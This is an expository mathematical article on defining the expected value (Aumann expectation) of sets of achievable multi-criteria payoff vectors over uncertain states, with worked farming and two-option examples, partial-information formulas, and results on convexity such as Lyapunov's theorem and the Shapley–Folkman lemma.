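# How to average sets of achievable payoff vectors over uncertain states of the world

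## Payoff vectors, achievable sets and states

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not yet know. In its textbook form, each act has exactly one outcome in each possible state of the world, and each outcome has one score, its utility. The theory ranks acts by expected utility, which is the average of those scores weighted by the probabilities of the states. Many real decisions do not fit this form, because an act may leave open a range of outcomes in each state, and each outcome may need several scores if it matters on several counts or to several people. Taking the expectation then means averaging sets of score lists, one set for each state. The result is itself a set, called the average set or Aumann expectation.

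*A framework for expected capability sets* (Fayard, Rios Insua and Tsoukiàs, 2025) illustrates how such sets arise with a region that grows rice and wine on two kinds of land, a wet valley and sunny hillside terraces. A year is rainy with probability 1/4, sunny with probability 1/4 and normal with probability 1/2. Heavy rain floods the valley but helps the rice on the terraces. Strong sun helps wine in the valley but hurts both crops on the terraces. One farmer, Alice, holds all the terraces, and her neighbour Bob holds the valley. A public authority is considering dividing the land differently. Alice decides how to split her land between the crops, so the authority cannot say what she will harvest in a rainy year. It can, however, identify the set of rice and wine combinations that a given division would let her harvest in each kind of weather.

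If everyone agreed how much wine is worth a unit of rice, the authority could score every harvest on the menu, take the best score in each kind of weather, and compute an ordinary expected utility. Without such a rate, it cannot always tell which harvest is better. For example, one harvest might be 8 units of rice and 2 of wine, and another 4 of rice and 6 of wine. The first scores higher if rice counts double (18 to 14), and the second scores higher if wine does (16 to 12).

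One response is to keep every plausible utility function and act only on what they agree about. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) uses a model of this kind, the expected multi-utility model, in which a person has a set of utility functions and counts one lottery as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Where the functions conflict, the person reserves judgment. This approach is coherent and needs no weights, but it can leave some pairs of lotteries unranked.

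### Policies that give people options

The idea that a policy should be judged by the options it opens, and not only by what people end up with, comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began in the 1970s and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as a person's achieved "doings and beings", such as being well-nourished or educated, and capabilities as the real opportunities to achieve them. Someone who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no car lacks a real opportunity to vote, and therefore lacks the capability.

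A set of payoff vectors also shows which payoffs can be achieved together. The encyclopedia gives the example of a poor single parent who can take a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children, but not both. A list of her best achievable scores for income and for care would make her look well off, because it leaves out the fact that no single choice gives her both.

Capability theorists also disagree about weights. Nussbaum argues that the ten capabilities on her list are incommensurable, so they have no relative weights and nobody may trade one off against another. Sen has been vaguer, but on one common reading he wants each group to set its own weights, so an analyst has none to start from on either view.

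The policy-maker in Fayard and colleagues also does not try to guess which item on the menu a citizen will pick. The policy-maker may not know the citizen's preferences, and aims to widen people's freedom without telling them how to live. Fayard and colleagues borrow Sen's argument that a menu with several items is better than one with only the citizen's favorite of those items, because it offers more choice, even though the citizen would end up with the same item either way. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to carry the whole set through the calculation, and those who reject it may still want to because the weights are missing.

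### States, vectors and correspondences

A *state* is one of the ways the world may turn out. The states cover every possibility and no two can both occur, so exactly one comes true. Each state s has a probability p(s) above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1. With finitely many states, as in the farming case, every average is a weighted sum.

A *payoff vector* is a list of numbers, one for each criterion or each person, with larger numbers always better. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in the *Philosophical Review*, point out that the framework of social choice theory, which combines the preferences or utilities of many individuals, applies to dimensions of any kind. In game theory the entries usually belong to people. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives each player one entry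 and takes the probabilities of the states from a common prior. The two cases differ in what a weight means. A weight on a criterion expresses its importance, while a weight on a person expresses how much that person's welfare is to count, which is a question of fairness.

The expected value of a payoff vector that varies with the state is the probability-weighted average of each entry. Suppose Alice harvests (8, 2), meaning 8 units of rice and 2 of wine, in a rainy year, which has probability 1/4, and (4, 6) in any other year. Her expected rice is 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 4 = 5, and her expected wine is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 6 = 5. Her expected vector is therefore (5, 5), which differs from her actual harvest in both states.

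Averaging in this way takes for granted that a rise from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a rise from 6 to 7. Tonnes of rice may well fail that test for a family close to hunger, so the entries should be scores for which it holds, such as a separate utility for each criterion. Given such scores, the expected vector has a close link to the multi-utility model. Let the set of utility functions consist of all weighted totals of the criteria, with no weight negative. All of them agree that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected vector is at least as high in every entry. (To see that agreement requires this, put all the weight on one criterion at a time.)

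An *achievable set* is the set of all payoff vectors that someone can reach in a given state. It may be a short list or a continuum, as it is for Alice, who can shift the boundary between her crops by any distance. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, require such a set to be non-empty, bounded and closed. Boundedness reflects finite resources. Closedness means that if achievable vectors get arbitrarily close to some vector, that vector is achievable too. Without closedness, there may be no best choice even on a single criterion. For example, there is no largest real number below 10.

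A rule that assigns an achievable set to every state is a *correspondence*. In the farming case, each way of dividing the land gives Alice one correspondence and Bob another. If every achievable set holds a single vector and every vector has a single entry, the correspondence just assigns a numerical payoff to each state, and these payoffs can be averaged in the usual way.

### Sums, hulls and frontiers

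Averaging numbers takes multiplication and addition, and both have versions for sets. *Scaling* a set by a positive number means multiplying every vector in it by that number. Scaling by 1/2, for example, halves the set's size and its distance from the origin. The *Minkowski sum* A + B is the set of all vectors x + y with x in A and y in B. Geometrically, it is everything covered by copies of B when one copy is placed with its origin at each point of A. If A is the pair of points (0, 0) and (1, 0), and B is the pair (0, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is the four corners of a square. If each pair is replaced by the line segment between its points, the sum is the full square.

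If only expected payoffs matter, lotteries also enlarge a person's achievable set to its *convex hull*. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, with weights that add up to 1, and a lottery that uses those weights as probabilities has that point as its expected payoff.

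Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who wants to reach work within 40 minutes as often as possible and also wants a short trip on average. The commuter can cycle or take the train, which may well be late because of a strike. No fixed rule gives both a probability above 90% of arriving on time and an average trip under 27 minutes. The commuter can achieve both with a lottery at the outset between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling. With d criteria, any point in the convex hull of the original points can be reached by a lottery over at most d + 1 of them.

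After the lottery, though, the commuter follows one rule or the other, and the point in between is only an expectation. Whoever builds the model must therefore choose whether to count such points as achievable. Arieli and colleagues count them, defining the achievable set in a state as the convex hull of the payoff vectors that the available actions give. Fayard and colleagues also allow achievable sets that are just lists of points.

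One vector *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The *dominated region* of a set contains every vector that is no better on any criterion than some vector in the set, so it includes the set itself. With two criteria and no negative scores, each achievable point is the upper right corner of a rectangle that reaches down to the axes, and together the rectangles form a staircase shape. Adding a point inside the staircase doesn't change the shape. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs conclude that such a point adds nothing to a person's freedom. Their example is the option of going to work on one leg, for someone who can already walk there on two. Other researchers who measure freedom do give weight to dominated options.

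A vector is *Pareto efficient* if no other vector in the set dominates it. On a plot of two criteria, this means that no other achievable point lies directly above it, directly to its right, or anywhere in between. The efficient vectors make up the Pareto frontier. In a closed and bounded set, the frontier determines the whole dominated region, because every achievable vector is either efficient or dominated by an efficient one. To prove this, consider all the achievable vectors that are at least as high as a given one on every criterion. The one with the largest total must be efficient, since any vector that dominated it would also be in this group and have a larger total.

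The last tool brings weights back in, but all of them at once. Write w for a list of weights, one for each criterion, and w·x for the weighted total of the vector x, which is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when there are two criteria. The *support function* of a set A gives, for each list of weights, the highest weighted total in the set:

h(w) = max of w·x over all x in A.

In a drawing, the weights w set the slope of a line. If the line slides outwards across the set without turning, the last point it touches has the highest weighted total, which is h(w).

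Allowing lotteries leaves the support function unchanged. *Real Gaussian exponential sums via a real moment map* (2024) states this for any bounded set and its convex hull. A lottery's weighted total is an average of the weighted totals of the vectors it mixes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For the same reason, the support function cannot always be used to identify efficient vectors. In the set {(0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0)}, the vector (4, 4) is efficient but never determines a support value under non-negative weights (not both zero), because one of the outer vectors always has a higher total.

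### The running example

A small example with two states, two criteria and two options illustrates all of this. The numbers come from Fayard and colleagues, but the option labels a and b are new here.

| | State 1 (probability 1/2) | State 2 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | (2, 7) | (4, 3) |
| Option b | (3, 4) | (7, 2) |

The achievable set is A₁ = {(2, 7), (3, 4)} in state 1 and A₂ = {(4, 3), (7, 2)} in state 2. Each set contains only these two points, with no lotteries. In both states option b does better on the first criterion and option a on the second, so neither option dominates the other and all four vectors are efficient within their own sets. Moving from a to b gains 1 point on the first criterion and loses 3 on the second in state 1, but gains 3 and loses 1 in state 2.

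Neither state is better on both criteria. Only A₁ reaches 7 on the second criterion, with (2, 7), and only A₂ reaches 7 on the first, with (7, 2). In a drawing, the staircase for state 1 is tall and narrow, and the one for state 2 is low and wide.

With equal weights, w = (1, 1), the weighted total is the sum of the two scores. In state 1, option a totals 2 + 7 = 9 and option b totals 3 + 4 = 7, so the support value of A₁ is 9, attained by a. In state 2, option a totals 4 + 3 = 7 and option b totals 7 + 2 = 9, so the support value of A₂ is also 9, attained by b.

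## Defining the average through plans

In the running example, the best equal-weight total is 9 in each state, but someone who does not yet know the state needs one set that covers both states. A plan specifies which achievable vector to take in each state. The average of the two sets is the set of expected vectors of all such plans.

In *Random correspondences as bundles of random variables* (2001), Castaldo and Marinacci trace this approach to Aumann's *Integrals of set-valued functions* (1965). They describe a correspondence as a "bundle" of its selections, where "selection" is the usual mathematical term for a plan. The advantage of this approach is that a plan is a vector that varies with the state, so the ordinary theory of expected values applies to it.

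### The procedure

1. Establish who chooses, and what that person will know about the state when choosing.
2. List the plans that this knowledge allows.
3. Compute the expected vector of each plan, using the probabilities of the states as weights.
4. Collect the expected vectors into one set.

Suppose one person chooses after learning the state. They can take either option in either state, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 plans.

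| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Expected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | (2, 7) | (4, 3) | (3, 5) |
| a in state 1, b in state 2 | (2, 7) | (7, 2) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| b in state 1, a in state 2 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| b in both states | (3, 4) | (7, 2) | (5, 3) |

The vector (4.5, 4.5) dominates (3.5, 3.5), although every vector in these plans is efficient in its own state. In each state, the plan that yields (3.5, 3.5) gives up 3 points on one criterion to gain 1 on the other, with the criteria reversed between the two states. Either trade alone could suit someone, but together they lose 2 points on each criterion across the two states, or 1 point in expectation.

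With finitely many states there is a formula for the whole set. Write F(s) for the achievable set in state s. Then

E_p F = Σ p(s)F(s),

where the sum is a Minkowski sum over all the states. To see that this is the same set, take any vector in the sum. By the definition of a Minkowski sum, it equals Σ p(s)x(s) for some choice of x(s) from each F(s). That choice is a plan, and the vector is its expected value. Conversely, every plan's expected vector has this form and so lies in the sum. In the example, ½A₁ is {(1, 3.5), (1.5, 2)} and ½A₂ is {(2, 1.5), (3.5, 1)}, and adding one vector from each gives the four vectors in the table.

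Economists used the same operation before anyone applied it to uncertain states. Debreu (1967), in *Integration of Correspondences*, describes it as standard in equilibrium analysis. Each agent has a set of possible commodity bundles, and each possible total comes from choosing one bundle from each agent's set and adding them.

If the chooser can also use lotteries, each achievable set becomes the segment between its two points. Let q be the probability of taking b in state 1, and r the probability of taking b in state 2. The expected vector is then

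(3, 5) + q(0.5, −1.5) + r(1.5, −0.5).

As q and r range from 0 to 1, this formula covers the parallelogram whose corners are the four vectors in the table.

The first step is to establish who, if anyone, chooses from the set. If the set represents ignorance about the outcome, its members are possibilities rather than options. Castaldo and Marinacci mention work in decision theory that uses correspondences this way to model unforeseen contingencies. The plans and the average set are the same as before, but the decision-maker cannot count on getting the best plan. With equal weights, the expected total in the example could be as low as 7 or as high as 9. Castaldo and Marinacci prove that such a lower bound can also be computed without listing plans, from the probability that the whole achievable set falls inside a given region of outcomes.

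### Choosing before the state is known

The most common mistake is to use the full average set when someone must choose before knowing the state. If Alice had to sow her fields before learning the weather, for example, she could not follow the plan "a in state 1, b in state 2", because she would not yet know the state.

A person who must commit to one option has two plans, a in both states or b in both, with expected vectors (3, 5) and (5, 3). Lotteries over these plans add the segment between the two vectors. The only point on that segment with equal scores is (4, 4), which comes from tossing a fair coin between a and b. An analyst who used the full parallelogram would promise (4.5, 4.5), half a point more than the person can expect on each criterion.

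The achievable sets do not contain enough information to correct this mistake. If we swap the labels in state 2, so that a gives (7, 2) and b gives (4, 3), the achievable sets and their average stay the same. But committing to a then gives (4.5, 4.5), and committing to b gives (3.5, 3.5). Anyone who has to choose before learning the state must know which vectors belong to the same act, and a correspondence does not include that information.

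### Partial information

Often the chooser will know something about the state but not everything. Group the states into cells, so that the chooser can tell apart states in different cells but not states in the same cell. Let X be the set of acts on offer, and u(x, s) the payoff vector of act x in state s. The acts on offer must be the same throughout a cell, or the menu would give the state away. The chooser picks one act per cell, which makes the set of expected vectors

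Σ_C { Σ_{s in C} p(s)u(x, s) : x in X }.

The inner sum adds the weighted vectors of a single act over the states in cell C. The outer sum is a Minkowski sum over cells, because the choice in one cell does not restrict the choice in another. If lotteries are available, the convex hull of each set in braces takes the place of that set.

The formula gives the set for someone who must commit in advance when all the states are in one cell, and the full average set when every state has its own cell. Splitting a cell in two never removes a vector from the result, because the chooser can still take the same act in both parts.

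The formula also covers unreliable information, if each combination of a state and a signal counts as a separate state. Suppose a forecast names the true state with probability 3/4, whichever state it is. Taking a after a forecast of state 1 and b after a forecast of state 2 has the expected vector

3/8 × (2, 7) + 1/8 × (3, 4) + 1/8 × (4, 3) + 3/8 × (7, 2) = (4.25, 4.25).

Doing the opposite gives (3.75, 3.75), and ignoring the forecast gives (3, 5) or (5, 3) as before. With lotteries, the result is a thinner parallelogram with these four corners. It widens to the full parallelogram as the forecast becomes perfect, and flattens to the segment as the forecast becomes worthless.

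The gap between two such sets is the value of information when there are several criteria. With one criterion, that value is a single number. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) defines the expected value of an information structure (a rule for how signals depend on the state) as the expected utility of taking the best action after each signal. With several criteria, the gain depends on their weights. For equal weights, learning the state raises the best expected total from 8 to 9. Information has value in this example only if the ratio of the two weights is between 1/3 and 3. Someone who gives the first criterion more than three times the weight of the second would take b in both states anyway, and someone with the opposite priorities would always take a.

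Some comparisons hold for all weights. In 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell characterized when one information structure gives at least as high a maximal expected payoff as another in every decision problem (*Revealed Convex Preference*, 2026). *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this as a partial order on signals. Some pairs are therefore unranked, but a signal always ranks at least as high as a noisier version of itself.

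For any fixed weights, the weighted total is a single payoff, so by the single-criterion result the better-informed chooser can get at least as high a total. The support function of the better-informed set is therefore at least as high for every list of weights. If lotteries are available, both sets are convex, so the better-informed set contains the other one. Without lotteries, containment can fail. For example, the vector (4.25, 4.25) is available with the unreliable forecast but is not among the four vectors available with perfect information, because an unreliable forecast also works as a randomizing device.

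The conditional Aumann expectation is a standard concept with a similar name, but it answers a different question. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defines it alongside the unconditional version. Molchanov and Mühlemann (2019), in *Nonlinear expectations of random sets*, identify the conditional expectation of a random convex set by its support function, which is the conditional expectation of the set's own support function. Fissler and Molchanov (2025), in *Set-valued conditional functionals of random sets*, extend the construction from expectations to quantiles and measures of financial risk. In all of these, the limited information belongs to an observer, and the plan may still vary with the full state. In the running example, the conditional expectation for an observer with no information is the whole parallelogram, while the right set for a chooser with no information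 is the segment. In terms of support functions, the observer takes the highest weighted total in each state and then averages, while the chooser has to average first and then take the highest.

### Infinitely many states

If the state is a quantity such as rainfall, there may be a continuum of states, each with probability zero. An integral then takes the place of the weighted sum. Sambucini (2002), in *A survey on multivalued integration*, restates Aumann's definition for states t between 0 and 1:

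∫F = { ∫f : f is integrable, and f(t) is in F(t) for almost every t }.

The function f is again a plan, and "almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. A plan must now be measurable, which means that events such as "the first score is above 5" have a probability. It must also be integrable, which means that the average size of its vectors is finite.

Some correspondences have no measurable plan, so their integral is empty. Artstein and Burns (1975) point out in *Integration of Compact Set-Valued Functions* that this can happen even if the achievable sets have the same closure in every state. For instance, suppose a group of states is so irregular that it has no well-defined probability, and the achievable set is the rational numbers between 0 and 1 for states in the group and the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 for all other states. Under a measurable plan, the payoff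 would have a well-defined probability of being rational. But the payoff is rational exactly when the state is in the group, so no measurable plan exists.

Mild conditions rule this out. *Random sets and Choquet-type representations* (Ararat and Cetin, 2022) reviews a theorem that guarantees a measurable plan if the achievable sets are non-empty and closed and vary measurably with the state. The plan is also integrable if there is a function h with a finite integral such that no vector in F(t) is longer than h(t), a condition used in *An Elementary Proof that Integration Preserves Uppersemicontinuity* (Aumann, 1976).

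Under these conditions, and with finitely many criteria, the average is also closed and bounded. Ararat and Cetin show that if the achievable set is an interval whose endpoints depend on the state, the average is the interval between the expected endpoints. If the achievable set is a disc, the average is a disc with the expected center and the expected radius.

Without the bound, the integral may not be closed. In an example from Ararat and Cetin, the state u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the achievable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1/u) and (1, −1/u). Each triangle is closed, bounded and convex, but the triangles grow taller without limit as u approaches 0. The chooser can plan to take the upper corner (1, 1/u) when u is between d and ed, where e ≈ 2.718, and (0, 0) otherwise. The expected second score is then the integral of 1/u over that range, which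 is 1 however small d is, and the expected first score is about 1.718d. By making d small, the chooser can get as close as desired to (0, 1). No plan reaches (0, 1), because the first score is never negative. An expected first score of zero therefore requires taking (0, 0) with probability 1, which makes the expected second score zero too.

Because of such cases, many authors define the average to include the missing limit points. Ararat and Cetin call the set of expected vectors the Aumann integral and its closure the selection expectation. The two are the same when there are finitely many states and the achievable sets are closed and bounded.

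The integral is also a limit of the finite formula. Artstein and Burns divide an interval of states into short pieces, pick one state to represent each piece, and form the Minkowski sum of those states' sets, each weighted by the length of its piece. They prove that if these sums converge as the division becomes finer, in a sense they make precise, the limit is the Aumann integral. For closed and bounded achievable sets, the sums converge exactly when the sets have an integrable bound and their convex hulls vary measurably with the state.

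### Sets as points in a vector space

Debreu arrived at the same integral without starting from plans. He wanted it for economic models with a continuum of traders, where the sum over agents has to become an integral. In these models, the traders are the states, and a group's share of the population is its probability. He proposed treating each closed, bounded and convex set as a single point in a larger vector space, then using the existing theory of integration for vectors.

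This requires a way to measure the distance between sets. The Hausdorff distance is the smallest r for which every point of each set is within r of some point of the other. Hans Rådström proved that closed, bounded and convex sets can be placed in a vector space in a way that preserves these distances, Minkowski addition and multiplication by non-negative numbers. Sets can also be subtracted in this space, although the difference usually does not correspond to any set. Debreu then approximates a correspondence by simpler ones that take only finitely many sets as values. The integral of each approximation is a weighted Minkowski sum, and the integral of the original correspondence is the limit of these sums.

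The embedding requires the sets to be convex. In a vector space, two halves of a vector always add up to that vector. Convex sets obey this rule, but the two-point set {0, 1} does not, since ½{0, 1} + ½{0, 1} = {0, ½, 1}.

For integrable correspondences whose values are closed, bounded and convex, Debreu proved that his integral and the integral over plans are the same set. One half of the proof is short, because every plan stays inside the achievable sets, so its integral lies in Debreu's integral. For the other half, he takes a point in his integral, finds plans for the approximating correspondences whose integrals approach that point, and shows that a subsequence of these plans converges, in a weak sense, to a plan for the original correspondence. According to Sambucini, C. L. Byrne later observed that this argument needs extra conditions in some infinite-dimensional spaces, but this does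 not affect the case of finitely many criteria.

For sets that are not convex, Debreu treats states with positive probability separately. A state with probability p and achievable set A contributes pA. In the running example without lotteries, this gives the same four vectors as the table. For the remaining states, he replaces each achievable set with its convex hull. He shows that this gives the same result as plans do, because averaging over a continuum of states produces a convex set even when the individual sets are not convex. The two approaches therefore also agree for non-convex sets, but only because of this separate treatment. Sambucini notes that the construction by approximation is not well defined in general for non-convex values.

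Debreu's definition lets mathematicians carry over theorems about limits of integrals, which Sambucini says Aumann's definition lacks in general. Aumann's definition, which uses plans, is more useful to a decision-maker because every point of the average comes with a plan for reaching it.

### Properties and axioms

Most of the basic properties follow directly from the definition by plans. We state them here for finitely many states and closed, bounded achievable sets.

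- If every achievable set contains a single vector, the average set contains only the ordinary expected vector, because there is only one plan.
- If the achievable set is the same convex set A in every state, the average is A, because a convex set contains every weighted average of its own points.
- The average of F + G is the average of F plus the average of G, because a plan for F + G consists of a plan for F and a plan for G.
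- If F(s) is contained in G(s) in every state, the average of F is contained in the average of G, because every plan for F is also a plan for G.
- The support function of the average is the average of the support functions, because the best plan for given weights takes the best vector for those weights in each state.

The last property confirms the figure for equal weights in the running example. Each state's set has a support value of 9, so the average set does too, and (4.5, 4.5) attains it. For infinitely many states, Molchanov and Mühlemann write the same property as an exchange of expectation and supremum, meaning that the highest expected weighted total over all plans equals the expected value of the highest weighted total in each state.

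Ararat and Rudloff (2014), in *A characterization theorem for Aumann integrals*, work in the other direction and ask which properties single out the Aumann integral among all rules that turn a correspondence into a set. They consider closed convex sets that stay the same when any vector from a fixed cone is added to them. If the cone consists of all vectors with no positive entry, these are the closed convex dominated regions, extended to include negative scores. The theorem concerns rules with six properties:

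- The result for a sum of two correspondences is the sum of their results.
- Multiplying all the sets by a non-negative number multiplies the result by that number.
- If a sequence of correspondences grows towards F in every state, the results grow towards the result for F.
- If the set in every state is the same half-space, with its boundary through the origin, the result is that half-space.
- If the set in each state is the region dominated by one point on a fixed ray from the origin, the result has the same form or is empty. (A further clause excludes trivial rules.)
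- The result for F is the intersection of the results for its supporting half-spaces, which are the half-spaces that just contain F(s) in each state, one for each list of weights.

Ararat and Rudloff prove that a rule has all six properties exactly when it is the Aumann integral for some measure, an assignment of non-negative weights to groups of states. The measure is unique, but its total may differ from 1, so it need not be a probability. The total is 1 if, for some fixed point on the ray, the rule returns the region dominated by that point whenever that region is the achievable set in every state. Someone who accepts these properties is therefore committed to averaging by plans and to a definite set of probabilities.

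However, the theorem assumes convex sets and ignores dominated vectors, so it does not justify keeping (3.5, 3.5) in the average, or keeping the four vectors separate when lotteries are unavailable. Additivity can also be challenged, because a cautious decision-maker might count only what is achievable in every state, and so take the intersection of the dominated regions. With a single criterion, this means scoring each act by its worst result. An act that yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 scores 0, as does an act that yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, but their sum yields 1 in both states and scores 1. Molchanov and Mühlemann study rules like this, where the result for a sum contains the sum of the results and may be larger, and use them to describe the utility of portfolios of several assets.

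## When the sets are not convex

Suppose there is only one state, and its achievable set is A = {(0, 2), (2, 0)}. The average is then A itself. Now suppose we toss a fair coin that doesn't affect the achievable payoffs, and count heads and tails as two separate states. The achievable set is A in both. The plan that takes (0, 2) on heads and (2, 0) on tails has the expected vector (1, 1), so splitting the state changes the average to {(0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0)}, even though the achievable payoffs are the same as before.

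Kadets and Zavarzina (2024), in *Strong Law of Large Numbers for Random Sets in Banach Spaces*, give this fault as their main reason for working only with convex sets. The achievable set has the same distribution with or without the coin, so its expectation should be the same too.

Splitting a state of probability p + q into states of probability p and q replaces (p + q)A with pA + qA. No vector disappears, because (p + q)a = pa + qa for every a in A. But pA + qA also allows two different vectors a and b, and

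pa + qb = (p + q)c, where c = (pa + qb)/(p + q).

The vector c lies on the segment between a and b, so if A is convex, c is in A and the split changes nothing. Conversely, if no split changes anything, then pA + qA = (p + q)A for all positive p and q. When p + q = 1, this gives pA + qA = A, so A contains every weighted average of two of its points and is therefore convex.

In the running example, splitting state 1 into two equally likely halves adds two vectors to the original four. Taking a in one half and b in the other gives (3.25, 4.25) if the chooser takes a in state 2, and (4.75, 3.75) if the chooser takes b. None of the other vectors dominates (4.75, 3.75), so the split can affect a decision. Someone who needs at least 3.5 on the second criterion, and otherwise wants as much as possible on the first, could expect 4.5 on the first before the split and 4.75 after. Someone who ranks vectors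 by a weighted total gains nothing, because splitting does not change the support function.

We can test a result for this fault by adding an irrelevant fair coin toss to the description of every state and computing the average again. If E is the original average, the new one is ½E + ½E, which equals E exactly when E contains the midpoint of every two of its points. For a closed set, this is equivalent to convexity. An average can pass this test even if some of the achievable sets are not convex. For example, suppose there is one criterion and two equally likely states. If the achievable scores are from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3 in one state, and from 0 to 1 in the other, the average is the whole interval from 0 to 2.

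Non-convexity has another odd effect: moving probability to a state with a larger achievable set can remove vectors from the average.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to allow lotteries and replace every achievable set with its convex hull. Pichler (2018) notes in *Geometry Of The Expected Value Set And The Set-Valued Sample Mean Process* that the average of the hulls is the hull of the average, so an analyst can also average first and take the hull afterward. For the set A, the result is the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), however many states the description has. If the chooser can randomize and only expected payoffs matter, the added points are real options and should be included. The case for convexifying is weaker if the two entries are payoffs to different people, because (1, 1) then represents a fair coin toss that gives one person 2 and the other nothing.

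Another remedy is to treat states as separate only when the chooser can observe the difference and act on it. Heads and tails are then separate states only if the chooser sees the coin before choosing. Otherwise they belong to one cell in the formula for partial information, and the set stays {(0, 2), (2, 0)}. Each vector in the average still corresponds to a plan that someone could carry out. However, the result now depends on a judgment about what is observable, and almost anyone can observe some irrelevant event, such as the position of the second hand on a watch. A chooser who is free to act on such events can get close to every point that lotteries would add. The remedy is therefore most useful where the chooser is not free to do so, as with a tax office that has to treat identical cases identically.

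Another option is to use a different average. *Expectations of Random Sets and Their Boundaries Using Oriented Distance Functions* (2009) argues that an expected set has no natural definition, because closed sets do not form a linear space, and reviews several candidates. One of them keeps the points that belong to the random set with at least a given probability. Splitting a state changes neither these probabilities nor the expected capability set of Fayard and colleagues. An average of this kind requires neither lotteries nor a judgment about what the chooser can observe. But a vector in it need not be the expected payoff of any plan, so the chooser may be unable to obtain it.

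### When no state has positive probability

Splitting the certain state into k equally likely states gives k + 1 evenly spaced points on the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The points get closer together as k grows, and with a continuum of states the average is the whole segment. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) states the general rule that if a set is the same in every state and the probability space has no atoms, the set's expectation is its convex hull. An atom is an event of positive probability that cannot be divided into two events of positive probability. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) illustrates the difference with a quantity spread along a line. A boundary between two zones can go anywhere if the quantity is spread continuously, but if it comes in seven indivisible lumps, each lump has to go entirely to one zone.

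If there are no atoms, the average is convex even if none of the achievable sets is convex, and the sets can differ from state to state. According to Debreu, the statistician David Blackwell proved this for a constant set, and Hans Richter generalized it to any correspondence.

The proof uses a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. Suppose a rule assigns a vector to every event, and the vector of a union of separate events is the sum of their vectors. If the rule has no atoms, the vectors it assigns form a convex set. Debreu derives Richter's theorem from this in a few lines. Let f and g be two plans with expected vectors y and z. Assign to each event E the pair made up of the integrals of f and g over E. The impossible event gets (0, 0) and the certain event gets (y, z). By Lyapunov's theorem, for any α between 0 and 1 there is an event E that gets (αy, αz). The plan that follows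 f on E and g everywhere else has the expected vector αy + (1 − α)z, so every point between y and z is in the average.

An event with probability α is not always enough. Suppose the state t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the achievable set is {(0, 2), (4t, 0)}. Always taking (0, 2) gives that vector, and always taking (4t, 0) gives (2, 0) in expectation. Taking (4t, 0) only when t is below 1/2 gives (0.5, 1), which falls short of the midpoint (1, 1). Taking it when t is between 1/4 and 3/4 gives exactly (1, 1). (Taking it when t is above 1/2 is better still, at (1.5, 1).)

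*A Unified Theory of Scale* presents one of several proofs of Lyapunov's theorem, following Joram Lindenstrauss's proof of 1966. Suppose the chooser follows plan f with probability q(t) in state t, and plan g otherwise. The functions q that give the same expected vector form a convex set, and a compactness argument shows that this set has an extreme point, a function that is not the midpoint of two others in the set. Suppose an extreme q stayed away from both 0 and 1 throughout some event of positive probability. With d criteria, divide that event into d + 1 pieces. Each piece contributes a vector with d entries, and d + 1 such vectors are always linearly dependent, so q can be raised or lowered slightly on the pieces, by amounts that are not all zero, without changing the expected vector. The opposite adjustment also leaves the expected vector unchanged, so q is the midpoint of two other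 functions in the set and cannot be extreme. An extreme q must therefore be 0 or 1 in almost every state, and the chooser can get the same expected vector without a lottery.

This kind of convexity depends on the model having a continuum of states. The plan needs no coin because the choice can vary with the state instead, but this requires the chooser to observe the state finely enough. A farmer who learns only whether the year was wet or dry can distinguish just two cases, whatever the distribution of rainfall, so convexity is no longer guaranteed.

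Some models mix a continuum of states with a few states of positive probability, called atoms, and the average may then have gaps. Suppose the achievable set is {(0, 2), (2, 0)} in every state, one state has probability p, and the rest of the probability is spread over a continuum. If p is at most 1/2, the average is the whole segment between these two points. If p is 0.6, it is two shorter segments, from (0, 2) to (0.8, 1.2) and from (1.2, 0.8) to (2, 0). D'Agata (2005), in *Star-shapedness of Richter-Aumann integral on a measure space with atoms*, gives conditions under which such an average is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line inside the set. D'Agata uses this to prove that certain games and markets have an exact equilibrium when the atoms, which stand for large players or traders, are small enough.

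### How far from convex a finite average can be

With finitely many states, the average may have gaps, but their size is bounded. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved the main result in private correspondence, and the economist Ross Starr published it in 1969. Fradelizi, Madiman and colleagues (2017) point out in *The convexification effect of Minkowski summation* that two algebraists, Emerson and Greenleaf, independently proved, also in 1969, that averages of a set with itself approach its convex hull.

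By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, any point in the convex hull of a Minkowski sum of sets in d dimensions can be written as a sum of one point from the hull of each set, with at most d of these points lying outside the sets themselves. So if a chooser can reach an expected vector using lotteries in every state, the chooser can reach the same vector using lotteries in at most d states. With two criteria and a hundred states, the chooser needs lotteries in at most two states.

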